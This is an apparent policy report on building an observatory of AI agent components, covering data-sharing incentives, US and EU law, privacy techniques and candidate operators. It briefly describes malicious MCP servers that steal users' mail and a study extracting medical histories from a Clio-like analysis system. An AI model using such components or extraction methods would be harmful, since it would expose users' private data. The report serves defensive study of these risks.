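If only contributors can access the shared data, a company that withholds its own gets nothing, so sharing is worthwhile once two others do it. But no company wants to be first or second. Three companies could solve this by signing an agreement that takes effect only when all three have joined.

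Real companies aren't equal, however. Suppose the largest host's data are worth 10 to each company, but it would lose 40 in commercial advantage by sharing them. Joining would give it 18 from the others' data and 10 from its own, leaving a net loss of 12, so it would stay out even though its data are worth 90 to the other nine. If each of those nine paid it 2 to join, all ten would be better off.

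A company may also gain little from sharing its own data, since it already has them. If it benefits only from other companies' data, four companies have to start sharing together instead of three. Companies can meet a quota with old or trivial records, so the observatory has to check quality as well as volume.

The biggest problem with excluding companies is that their users remain exposed. A small host with no data to offer still needs to know that an email server is stealing mail. An observatory could send confirmed warnings to everyone and reserve detailed statistics for contributors, but this weakens the incentive to share. If warnings account for half the value of the data, sharing is worthwhile for a company only when at least four others also share, so five companies would have to start together.

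### What voluntary schemes have achieved

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit group of security companies, applies a version of the contributors-only rule by requiring members to supply a minimum amount of threat intelligence. The alliance is good evidence that competitors will accept a quota, but the amount of data they exchange doesn't show how many attacks they prevent.

Sector sharing centres generally rely more on goodwill. The US government has encouraged industries to set them up since 1998, and 19 technology companies announced one for their industry in January 2001. The trade publication Network Computing reports that members typically wait for others to share first. It cites Gordon and colleagues' theory for this but gives no figures.

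Better evidence comes from the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which sends technical signs of attacks, called indicators, directly between participants' computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), most of the indicators come from government agencies, although companies can also contribute. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor stopped taking part. An observatory that depends on one large company could similarly lose most of its data if that company stopped contributing.

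Supporters of sharing also point to the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* credits cooperation between companies and the government with containing the attackers in the United States and alerting 80 other countries. This is one case, described by a firm that favours renewing the law on sharing, and nobody knows how the response would have gone without that cooperation.

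Aviation instead has a scheme in which individuals make the reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes their names and issues alerts about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

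Like this system, an observatory could have an operator that doesn't punish people and offer limited immunity for honest mistakes. A developer who had accidentally published a skill that logs passwords might then report it early. But immunity for individuals doesn't give a lab a reason to release its usage data. Voluntary reports also can't measure how common a problem is, because some people report more than others. Stein and colleagues note that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths by monitoring and investigating accidents, but only in high-income countries. That supports thorough investigation more than confidential reporting.

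AI labs have begun to share some information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum could be a good starting point for a component-sharing scheme because its members make several of the main hosts, and Microsoft owns GitHub and npm. But it has no contribution rule like the Cyber Threat Alliance's, and it doesn't include smaller registries such as Smithery.

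The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The centre might share a warning about a malicious payment server, but probably not routine counts of the components that banks use.

### Legal protection in the United States

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of sharing data. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies may exchange "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government for security purposes without breaking antitrust law. They must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.

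The protection covers only part of what an observatory needs. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify threats such as a method of defeating a security control. The hash of a malicious server would probably qualify, but a count of all installed servers, most of them harmless, probably would not. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update.

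Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act doesn't permit companies to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. Host makers could warn each other about a malicious publisher, but agreeing to block it might cause antitrust problems, so each should decide for itself whether to do so. The Act also doesn't permit federal agencies to share indicators only with companies that contribute. A private observatory could share only with contributors, but a federal one would need another way to discourage free riding.

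State and local governments can't use indicators they receive under the Act to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activity, although they can use them to inform cybersecurity rules. This limit makes companies more willing to share data but reduces what some authorities can do with it.

The Act may not last. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). On 3 February 2026 the president signed a renewal to 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long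 renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

If the Act lapses again, information that companies shared before the expiry date will still be protected. Daniel says the uncertainty hasn't caused "too much change" in sharing, but may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. An observatory would be a new scheme, so the uncertainty could affect it more than it affects existing groups.

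### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

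Manufacturers file each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response teams in countries where the product is available. The reports aren't public, so an observatory would need an agreement with these bodies even to get totals.

A company that makes a downloadable host, or publishes an MCP server as part of its business, probably counts as a manufacturer. It might count even if its official server is free. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) quotes draft text that treated software as commercial if the manufacturer used it to make money from other services. Remote servers are harder to classify. The Act covers remote components that a product needs in order to work, but an independent server that a user connects to a host may not be part of anyone's product. Skills may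 also fall outside the Act, since it defines software as computer code and about 90% of ClawHub's skills contain no code files.

Open-source authors are mostly exempt. The draft excluded people who contribute individually to free projects, and it didn't count hosting open-source software on a public repository as putting it on the market. ds9a.nl's *EU CRA* points out that the final compromise puts most of these exclusions in its preamble, which courts still take into account. The Act has lighter rules for "stewards", organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), stewards must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. The OpenClaw Foundation might be a steward for OpenClaw itself, but probably not for skills written by thousands of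 strangers.

The Act might not have required anyone to report postmark-mcp. The package's publisher was the attacker, Postmark's product had no flaw, npm only distributed the package, and the hosts worked as designed. A host maker might have had to report a severe incident if it learned that the server was compromising its users' data, but it could argue that its product remained secure. Koi could have reported the server voluntarily, because ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says any person or organisation may use the platform.

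Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The duty will have little practical effect for now. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

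Even then, most component publishers won't have to report, because they supply only part of a system. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information it needs, but exempts suppliers that publish tools under an open-source licence. A company that uses an open-source MCP server in its hiring agent would have to report a serious incident without any right to information from the server's author. Article 55 already requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but an incident caused by a component may not always count as one involving their model.

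| Law | Publisher | Host | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Protected if it chooses to share indicators | Same | Same |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Must report if it supplies software commercially; hobbyists are exempt | Must report problems with its own product | Usually exempt if it only hosts open-source software |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Rarely covered | Covered if its maker provides a high-risk system | Not covered |

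### A minimum shared record

Since none of these three laws requires companies to supply routine data on components, an observatory should ask for as little as possible. One record per component version per day, without prompts, tool inputs or users' names, would be enough for many of the decisions described in earlier sections.

| Field | Use | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Component's ID and package name or remote address | Matches records from different companies | Low for public components, high for private ones |
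| Version and hash of each file, or of a remote server's tool descriptions | Identifies exactly what people installed | Low |
| Publisher's account name | Links components from the same source | Low, but higher for a verified legal identity |
| First and last dates seen | Shows when the component appeared and whether it persists | Low |
| Number of machines or accounts with the component | Measures exposure | High |
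| Number of machines or accounts that reported | Separates a real fall from missing data | High |
| Number of calls | Measures use | High |
| Users' industry, in broad groups | Shows where agents are spreading | High |
| Finding, its status and the scanner's version | Lets others check a warning | Moderate, because a false accusation could lead to a lawsuit |
| Date the company learned of a problem | Measures how fast companies respond | Very high |
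| Action taken and its date | Shows whether users remain exposed | Moderate |

Companies would probably be most reluctant to share the date of discovery, because it could show that they had missed the EU's 24-hour reporting deadline or left customers exposed for weeks. An observatory could wait until an incident had ended before asking for the date, and publish only an average across companies.

Companies would also object to giving the number of reporting machines, which reveals the size of their customer base. Asking only for the share of machines running a given server would hide this, but also the number of people at risk. A server on 30 of every 10,000 machines is on 3,000 machines at a company with a million reporting machines, but only 30 at a company with 10,000. Broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 machines, would be accurate enough for many warnings and less useful to competitors.

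Three host makers could begin by sharing the identifying fields, dates and confirmed findings. Sharing these would place little burden on them, and the data that describes a threat has the best legal protection in the United States. They could add banded counts once the scheme had shown that it could keep data secure.

Governments may have to compel companies to share data on calls and users' industries. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary requests can produce a biased sample, since some companies will cooperate more than others. They suggest the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 as a model because it lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. The office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Under a similar arrangement, a financial regulator could learn how many payments agents make without requiring labs to share their logs with competitors.

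## Limiting what the data reveal about users

Daily counts of installed components reveal little about any one person, especially if companies report them as ranges. Records of individual tool calls are much more sensitive. Even if the host deletes everything the user typed, a log of only the tool's name, the time and the account can reveal an illness or an unannounced corporate takeover.

### What one record can disclose

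Suppose a host records this call and discards the inputs and the result:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Account | j.marsh@northgate-foods.example |
| Tool | book_dialysis_session |
| Time | Tuesday 3 March 2026, 06:40 |

Anyone who reads the record can guess that J. Marsh, or a close relative, has kidney failure. Other tool names in the same row would reveal other private matters. The name "check_bankruptcy_status" suggests money trouble, and "draft_tribunal_claim" suggests a legal dispute, perhaps with Northgate Foods, which may itself hold the record if the call went through its gateway. If J. Marsh is the finance director, "open_merger_data_room" suggests that the company is planning a deal.

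Replacing the email address with a code helps only a little. The law firm Freshfields cites an example from EU data-protection regulators in which working in the finance department and leaving after 8 pm may each be common, but a dataset that combines them may single out one employee. A tool name and a time could likewise single out one user.

Most tool names reveal less than these. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for 1,000 invented users, which produced 67,950 calls. A language model then guessed 17 facts about each user. It was right 18.0% of the time with no records, 26.3% with the records of one task, and 32.8% with the records of all four tasks linked. With only tool names, descriptions and the order of calls, it was right 14.5% of the time, less often than with no records.

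That is encouraging for an observatory that collects tool names without inputs. But the result is an average over tools from 25 servers, and Duan and colleagues' definition of a record doesn't include the time of the call. A tool name like "book_dialysis_session" is revealing by itself. The model recovered only 35 of 16,000 names, phone numbers and other identifiers, so the main danger is a record that already has an account attached. Profiling costs about one cent per task with the cheapest of the four models tested.

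Encrypted traffic can still reveal information about users. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that the size and timing of encrypted messages can be enough to tell agents' activities apart. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) infers prompts and personal traits from which websites an agent visits and when.

The table ranks the data an observatory might want, from least to most sensitive.

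| Data | What it can reveal about users | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Public listings | Nothing, though entries can expose a publisher's systems | Choosing whom to question |
| Totals for each component | Little, unless the group is small | Issuing a warning |
| Components on one machine | Lasting facts, such as a long-term illness | Finding affected users |
| Tool name, time and account for each call | Habits and events, such as an appointment or a lawsuit | Measuring use |
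| Inputs to each call | Names, places, amounts and searches | Measuring the size of payments |
| Full contents, including prompts and results | Medical letters, contracts and source code | Investigating one incident |

### Avast and VirusTotal

Security companies are among the most promising sources of component data, but one of them sold its customers' data for years. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the antivirus company Avast of collecting people's browsing records through its security software and browser extensions, storing them indefinitely and selling them without adequate notice or consent. The records revealed religious beliefs, health concerns and financial status. Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold the records to more than 100 buyers between 2014 and 2020, and told its clients that it had data from over 100 million people, according to The Record.

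Avast claimed to have removed identifying information, but the FTC says Jumpshot's feeds contained a unique identifier for each browser, precise timestamps and the user's city. One contract allowed an advertising company to match individual users with data brokers' records. Avast settled the case, and the FTC's final order bans it from selling browsing data for advertising and requires it to pay $16.5 million, delete the data it transferred to Jumpshot and notify the people affected.

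An observatory that asked for a permanent machine code with every call would build the same kind of dataset. Its contracts should forbid recipients from identifying users or combining the data with other records, but a contract is a weak safeguard once recipients have the data. Omitting the machine code protects users more reliably.

Files uploaded to VirusTotal have exposed people without anyone selling their data. VirusTotal shares uploads with security companies to help them improve their products, and it lets paying customers obtain files that other people submitted. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* reports that in March 2022 Germany's federal cybersecurity office warned about organisations that automatically uploaded suspicious email attachments, some of them confidential documents. An agent that checks every file it handles this way could expose far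 more confidential documents.

### VirusTotal's upload rules for agents

VirusTotal's first instructions to agents encouraged them to upload files. In VirusTotal's *VTAI*, an agent that encounters a new file "should upload it" and has a duty to resubmit a file with more context if it notices suspicious behaviour that VirusTotal missed.

VirusTotal's current rules are much stricter. The agent first checks the file's hash, as in ClawHub's process, but a missing report "is not permission to submit it", and the agent may upload an unknown file only when the user explicitly asks. Before sending a user's own documents, internal code, credentials or personal data, the agent must explain that VirusTotal will share them and ask whether to proceed. Each account can attempt at most 500 uploads a day.

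A company that needs private analysis can pay for VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, which keeps files inside the organisation and deletes the reports after a set period. Some community plugins go further than the rules require. According to VirusTotal, the plugin for Hermes never uploads scripts or text automatically and has a blocklist for files that usually contain passwords and keys.

These rules are a good model for an observatory because they require the agent to look up what is already known, ask before taking more, and say who will receive it. But enforcement is weak. The submission tools don't ask for confirmation at each upload, so the user depends on the agent following the instructions and on the host's permission settings. Limiting uploads can also leave users without a verdict, because a hash that matches nothing produces none. If most users decline to upload an unfamiliar skill,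 VirusTotal may learn of a new attack later.

### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

Minimisation means collecting only what a decision requires. A regulator setting a rule on large payments, for example, needs bands of amounts, not the payees' names.

Short retention limits the damage from a leak or a change of policy, but it conflicts with long-term research. Symantec's old download records let researchers find attacks that had gone unnoticed for up to 30 months, and a company that deleted everything after 30 days would not have had those records. One compromise is to keep facts about components much longer than facts about machines. A security company could permanently store the date it first saw each hash and the daily total, but delete the codes that identify machines after a month. Researchers could still date an attack but could no longer trace it to its first victim.

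Minimum group sizes stop a company from publishing a total for a handful of people, but subtraction can still reveal that total. If a report gives 60 users of a server across all industries and 59 outside healthcare, the remaining user works in healthcare. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a similar example in which 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the last one must be high. A company therefore has to check each new total against everything it has already published.

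Secure aggregation produces a total without any single organisation receiving the individual answers. Suppose a machine has a certain server and should report a 1. It picks a random number below 1,000, such as 618, and sends it to one collector, then sends 383 to another. The two numbers add up to 1,001, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 1, but each number alone looks random. Each collector adds up the numbers it received from all machines, and the two sums together give the true total.

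The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on a common protocol for this. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two servers, neither of which sees an individual measurement as long as at least one of them is honest. The working group had planned to submit the protocol for approval by December 2023, but the 20th version, which appeared in October, is still a draft and needs revisions. The draft also discusses attackers who submit fake reports. An attacker who submits 99 of the 100 reports in a total can subtract them to learn the one real user's answer.

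### One million users and randomised response

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. It adds randomness so that there is a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

Randomised response is a simple version in which each machine adds the randomness itself. Suppose an observatory checks whether one million machines, one per user, have a particular component. Each machine reports the correct answer with a probability of three in four and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a machine that has the component as from one that doesn't. If one machine in 1,000 has the component, a "yes" from a machine raises the chance that it has the component from 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

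If p is the true share of users with the component, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The observatory can therefore estimate p by subtracting 0.25 from the share of "yes" answers and doubling the result. For a rare component, the margin of error works out as follows:

- Standard error of the "yes" share: √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000,000) = about 0.043 percentage points
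- Standard error of p, after doubling: about 0.087 points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.087 = about 0.17 points, or 1,700 people

The observatory should expect 250,500 "yes" answers if 1,000 people use the component and 250,000 if nobody does, but chance alone often moves the total by more than 500 either way. This means the observatory can't distinguish a component with 1,000 users from one with none. Collecting answers from more machines doesn't help if the component still has only 1,000 users, because the margin of error grows, reaching about 5,400 users with ten million machines.

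Searching many components at once produces more false positives. If nobody used any of the 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June, about 1,600 of them would still appear, by chance, to have more than 1,700 users.

A trusted central collector can produce a much more accurate count by adding up users' true answers and then changing the total by a small random amount. For the same threefold limit on what a result reveals, the 95% margin of error is about 3 people instead of 1,700. The table shows what an observatory would learn about three components under each method, again with one million users.

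| Method | 30 users | 1,000 users | 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 30 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum group of 50 | Hidden | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Noise from a central collector | 30 ± 3 | 1,000 ± 3 | 100,000 ± 3 |
| Randomised response | Lost in the noise | Lost in the noise | 100,000 ± 1,800 |

The margin of 3 applies to one component on one day. If each person can have 20 components and the limit covers all of them together, the margin rises to about 55. Publishing one component's total every day for a year would raise the margin from 3 to about 1,000 under the simplest accounting rule, though better methods reduce this. Repetition also weakens randomised response, because a machine that chose a fresh random answer every day would answer "yes" about 274 times in a year if it had the component and 91 times if it didn't, which would reveal whether its user had it.

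The central collector is accurate, but it requires one organisation to hold everyone's true answers. With secure aggregation, the two servers can each add their own noise before they combine their sums, which gives a margin of about 4 people without either server ever having the individual answers.

### Anthropic's Clio

Counts don't show what people use agents for. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find this out without having staff read conversations. One language model reads each conversation and notes, for example, what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar notes and drops any group with too few conversations or users. Another model writes a short description of each remaining group, and a final step checks for any remaining private information.

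Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Another team, at Imperial College London, spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic left out its business customers, so the pilot would reveal little about agents in company accounts departments.

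Clio's protections are practical safeguards without a mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of the system with invented medical conversations. An outsider who knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the pool extracted that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards and randomly samples from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on the attack remaining impractical.

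Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a one-off study, but it would be weaker for an observatory that ran the same analysis every month, because attackers would know when to act. Anthropic says it would revisit its assumptions if it supported studies over time. *Urania* (2025) describes an alternative with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, but the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone who discusses an illness in 50 conversations would get weaker protection.

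### Rare harmful components

Techniques that hide individuals also hide rare components, because a tool with 30 users looks much like private information shared by 30 people. The Imperial team linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, but plans to raise its minimums so that only extremely widely used tools could be recognised this way. That would protect a malicious server with a few hundred victims as well as a company's internal tools. Some of the worst attacks are even smaller. Several zero-day attacks in Symantec's records reached three machines or fewer, so even the central collector's margin of 3 could hide them.

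One reply is that trends and incidents should be reported separately. The observatory would publish totals with noise added to show trends, while anyone who found a harmful component would report its name, version and hash directly. Such a report needn't mention users. Researchers discovered the theft in postmark-mcp by reading its code, so differential privacy in npm's download counts would not have prevented the discovery.

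The reply works well for public components that someone can inspect. Once reviewers confirm that one is malicious, totals from hosts and security companies are enough to measure its spread. Anthropic already connects two routes in a limited way by passing aggregated results to its safeguards team when its studies reveal misuse.

Limiting what the data reveal about users can make malicious components harder to discover. A remote server may steal from one law firm and behave normally for everyone else, leaving no malicious file to inspect and only a faint trace in the totals. Finding it may require linked call records. The data holder could search those records itself and report only the server's address, keeping users' data in place. But the observatory would depend on each company to look, and two companies with one victim each might never notice the connection. Incident reports can also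 identify people. If a server had 12 users at one fertility clinic, naming the server and the date could identify them, so the observatory should leave out the victims' industry and location until the group is larger.

### EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether it applies to an observatory's data can depend on who holds them. In the leading case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing EU banks, sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. The comments were pseudonymised, meaning Deloitte couldn't tell from them alone who had written each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the board should have told the former shareholders and creditors about the transfer.

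The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling in EDPS v SRB that pseudonymised data aren't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform those people depends on whether the original holder could identify them when it collected the data. The court sent the case back to a lower court. The ruling concerns the data-protection law for EU institutions, which uses the same concept of personal data as the GDPR.

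Under the ruling, coded records from a host might fall outside the GDPR once they reach an observatory, provided the observatory can't identify anyone. The host would still have to tell its users about the transfer in advance. An observatory that also held a list of employees, or received matching records from a second company, might be able to identify people and lose the benefit of the ruling.

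Regulators are still working out the test for anonymity. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July consultation draft from the board of European data-protection authorities, says the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) lists three criteria: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific about an individual. The dialysis record fails all three if it still includes the account. A daily total of 40,000 users would normally pass, but a total of one might not.

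The law may change. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports a September proposal to state in the GDPR that pseudonymised data aren't personal data for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so an observatory should design its system for the current law.

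### Government surveillance

A government that can demand an observatory's records could find out who uses which tools, including tools for contacting journalists or finding an abortion clinic. Many privacy safeguards weren't designed for this threat. Anthropic's published threat model, for instance, assumes an outsider who works only from released data, and doesn't cover the company's own handling of conversations. Adding noise to a published total doesn't protect the true answers behind it from a court order.

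Randomised response protects people even then, because the collector never receives their true answers. Secure aggregation can also protect them if the two servers are in different countries and no single government can compel both. For most purposes, an observatory can avoid the problem by not holding records about individual users.

Requests for totals also need limits, because an official who asks how many machines have a component with a certain hash may be tracing malware or measuring support for a banned political group. An observatory could accept such requests only for components that reviewers have confirmed as malicious, set a minimum group size for answers by region, and publish each request once the investigation is over.

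## Choosing who operates the observatory

An observatory's privacy rules are only as reliable as the organisation that applies them. Even a careful operator can lose its funding or the trust of foreign governments. The world's main catalogue of software flaws came within a day of losing its funding in 2025, and a large antivirus company lost its American customers in 2024 because of where it is based.

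### What the operator needs

The operator needs access to records that registries don't publish, such as a host's count of installed servers, and legal power helps when a company refuses to supply them. It needs the technical skill to run a crawler every day for years, analyze malicious packages and notice when a count is wrong. It should be independent, meaning it doesn't make or sell the components and hosts it reports on. Its funding has to outlast the trends it studies, so a two-year grant is a poor basis for comparing 2026 with 2030. Because people in many countries install the same components, companies and governments abroad have to trust the operator enough to send it data and believe its findings.

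Some of these requirements conflict. Labs have the best data because they make the hosts, but that also means they can't be neutral about them. A regulator can demand records, but companies that fear a fine will volunteer little beyond what it demands. None of the eight kinds of candidate below meets every requirement.

### Government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to running an observatory. Stein built its monitor from public repositories, so no company had to give permission, and proposes that other governments use the same method. The institute understands both models and tools, and it can't fine anyone, which gives labs less reason to be guarded. But its published tool counts stop in February 2026 and cover only public tools. A government can also change an institute's priorities. In 2025, the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of the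 institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre has studied how organisations monitor individual AI systems, but counting components would be new work for it.

A cybersecurity agency is better prepared for emergencies. The EU's agency, ENISA, already runs the platform on which manufacturers report exploited flaws, and extending it to cover malicious components would be easier than building a new reporting centre. The main objection is that security is only part of the observatory's job. A financial regulator also wants to know about harmless payment tools, which an agency that deals with attacks has little reason to count.

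Regulators can make the firms they supervise answer questions, which few other candidates could do. The Bank of England, for example, could require banks to report how many payments their agents make. But firms would treat the observatory as part of enforcement. Aviation avoids this problem by having pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator. A financial regulator also has no authority over a hobbyist who publishes a skill or a hospital that installs it.

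### Companies and the foundation behind MCP

A lab or host maker has the most detailed evidence of use, because calls pass through its software. Anthropic could count calls to a connector without asking anyone for data. But it would have no data on calls from Codex or Cursor, and as the observatory's operator it would be judging its own directory alongside its competitors'. It also decides what outsiders can study, and it left business customers out of its pilot with university researchers.

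In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The protocol's official registry already publishes its server records, so the foundation could add dated snapshots and tool definitions without negotiating with a company for access. However, Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found it, so the foundation might hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. It also has no authority over ClawHub or other registries.

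Security companies can measure installations on customers' machines. Microsoft's Defender already lists agents and MCP servers on the computers it manages, and Microsoft could turn those lists into daily totals. But a security company sells protection against the danger it would be measuring, and customers may not want it to reuse their data. Some governments may also distrust a company because of its home country, as happened with Kaspersky.

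### Non-profits and universities

The Shadowserver Foundation shows that a non-profit can win trust across borders. It scans the internet for vulnerable machines, runs decoy systems that record attacks, and takes over addresses that malware uses, so that infected machines contact Shadowserver instead. According to its *Alliance Funding Flyer 2025*, it sends free daily reports to more than 9,000 organisations and to 201 national response teams covering 175 countries. In Help Net Security's *How the Shadowserver Foundation helps network defenders with free intelligence feeds*, the foundation puts the volume at about a billion events a day.

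Shadowserver could probably add remote MCP servers to its scans, but scanning can't find local servers or count calls. It also relies on companies and other members of its alliance to help pay for staff and scanning systems, as Senki's *CEO’s Wake Up!* explains, and on government grants for particular projects. The Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* page describes British funding for two months of work in early 2021, followed by an extension to early 2022. An observatory that relied on such short grants might have to stop collecting data partway through a trend.

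The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that develops security standards and training, has announced something much closer to an agent observatory. When it launched its CSAI Foundation, the alliance listed an "AI Risk Observatory" among six programmes for 2026 and described it as continuous monitoring and threat intelligence for agents. The alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports that the foundation gained authority in April to assign official identifiers to software flaws.

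The observatory still seems to be a plan. In August the CSAI Foundation announced a centre with the security company Rubrik, new research and three company members, but not the observatory. The foundation's existing products include a set of security controls, a professional credential and RiskRubric, a scanner that rates models and agents. Security MEA's *CSA Announces RiskRubric V2 to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reported that a new version of the scanner would follow later in the year. The new members, Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, all sell security products, so the observatory would need rules to stop them from influencing its findings.

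Universities have the strongest tradition of publishing methods and checking other people's results. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a university study, described more thorough checks of its malicious skills than the security companies did. But research teams tend to move on once they publish, and few can keep someone on call for weekend incidents. Other researchers could later retrieve only about a third of the skills the study had confirmed as malicious, a loss that a permanent archive would have prevented.

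| Candidate | Work under way in late 2026 | Missing or only planned |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A published count of public tools | Private data and a regular series |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Research on monitoring individual AI systems | A count of components |
| ENISA | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Routine data on harmless components |
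| Bank of England | Surveys of AI use in finance | Data from outside finance |
| Anthropic | Logs and totals from its own products | Other companies' data |
| Agentic AI Foundation | A public registry of MCP servers | Tool definitions, skills and dated snapshots |
| Microsoft | Lists of agents and servers on customers' computers | Public totals |
| Shadowserver Foundation | Internet scans and free daily reports | Local components and calls |
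| Cloud Security Alliance | Standards, certification and a risk scanner | Its AI Risk Observatory |
| Universities | Individual studies and privacy tests | A permanent archive and staff on call |

### The CVE funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier, so that a software company in Japan and a hospital in France know they mean the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the programme, and the non-profit research organisation MITRE runs it under contract.

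On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its funding to run the CVE program would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* gives the new expiry date as 16 March 2026.

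The service never stopped, but people began to prepare for it to end. According to The Stack, a board member announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

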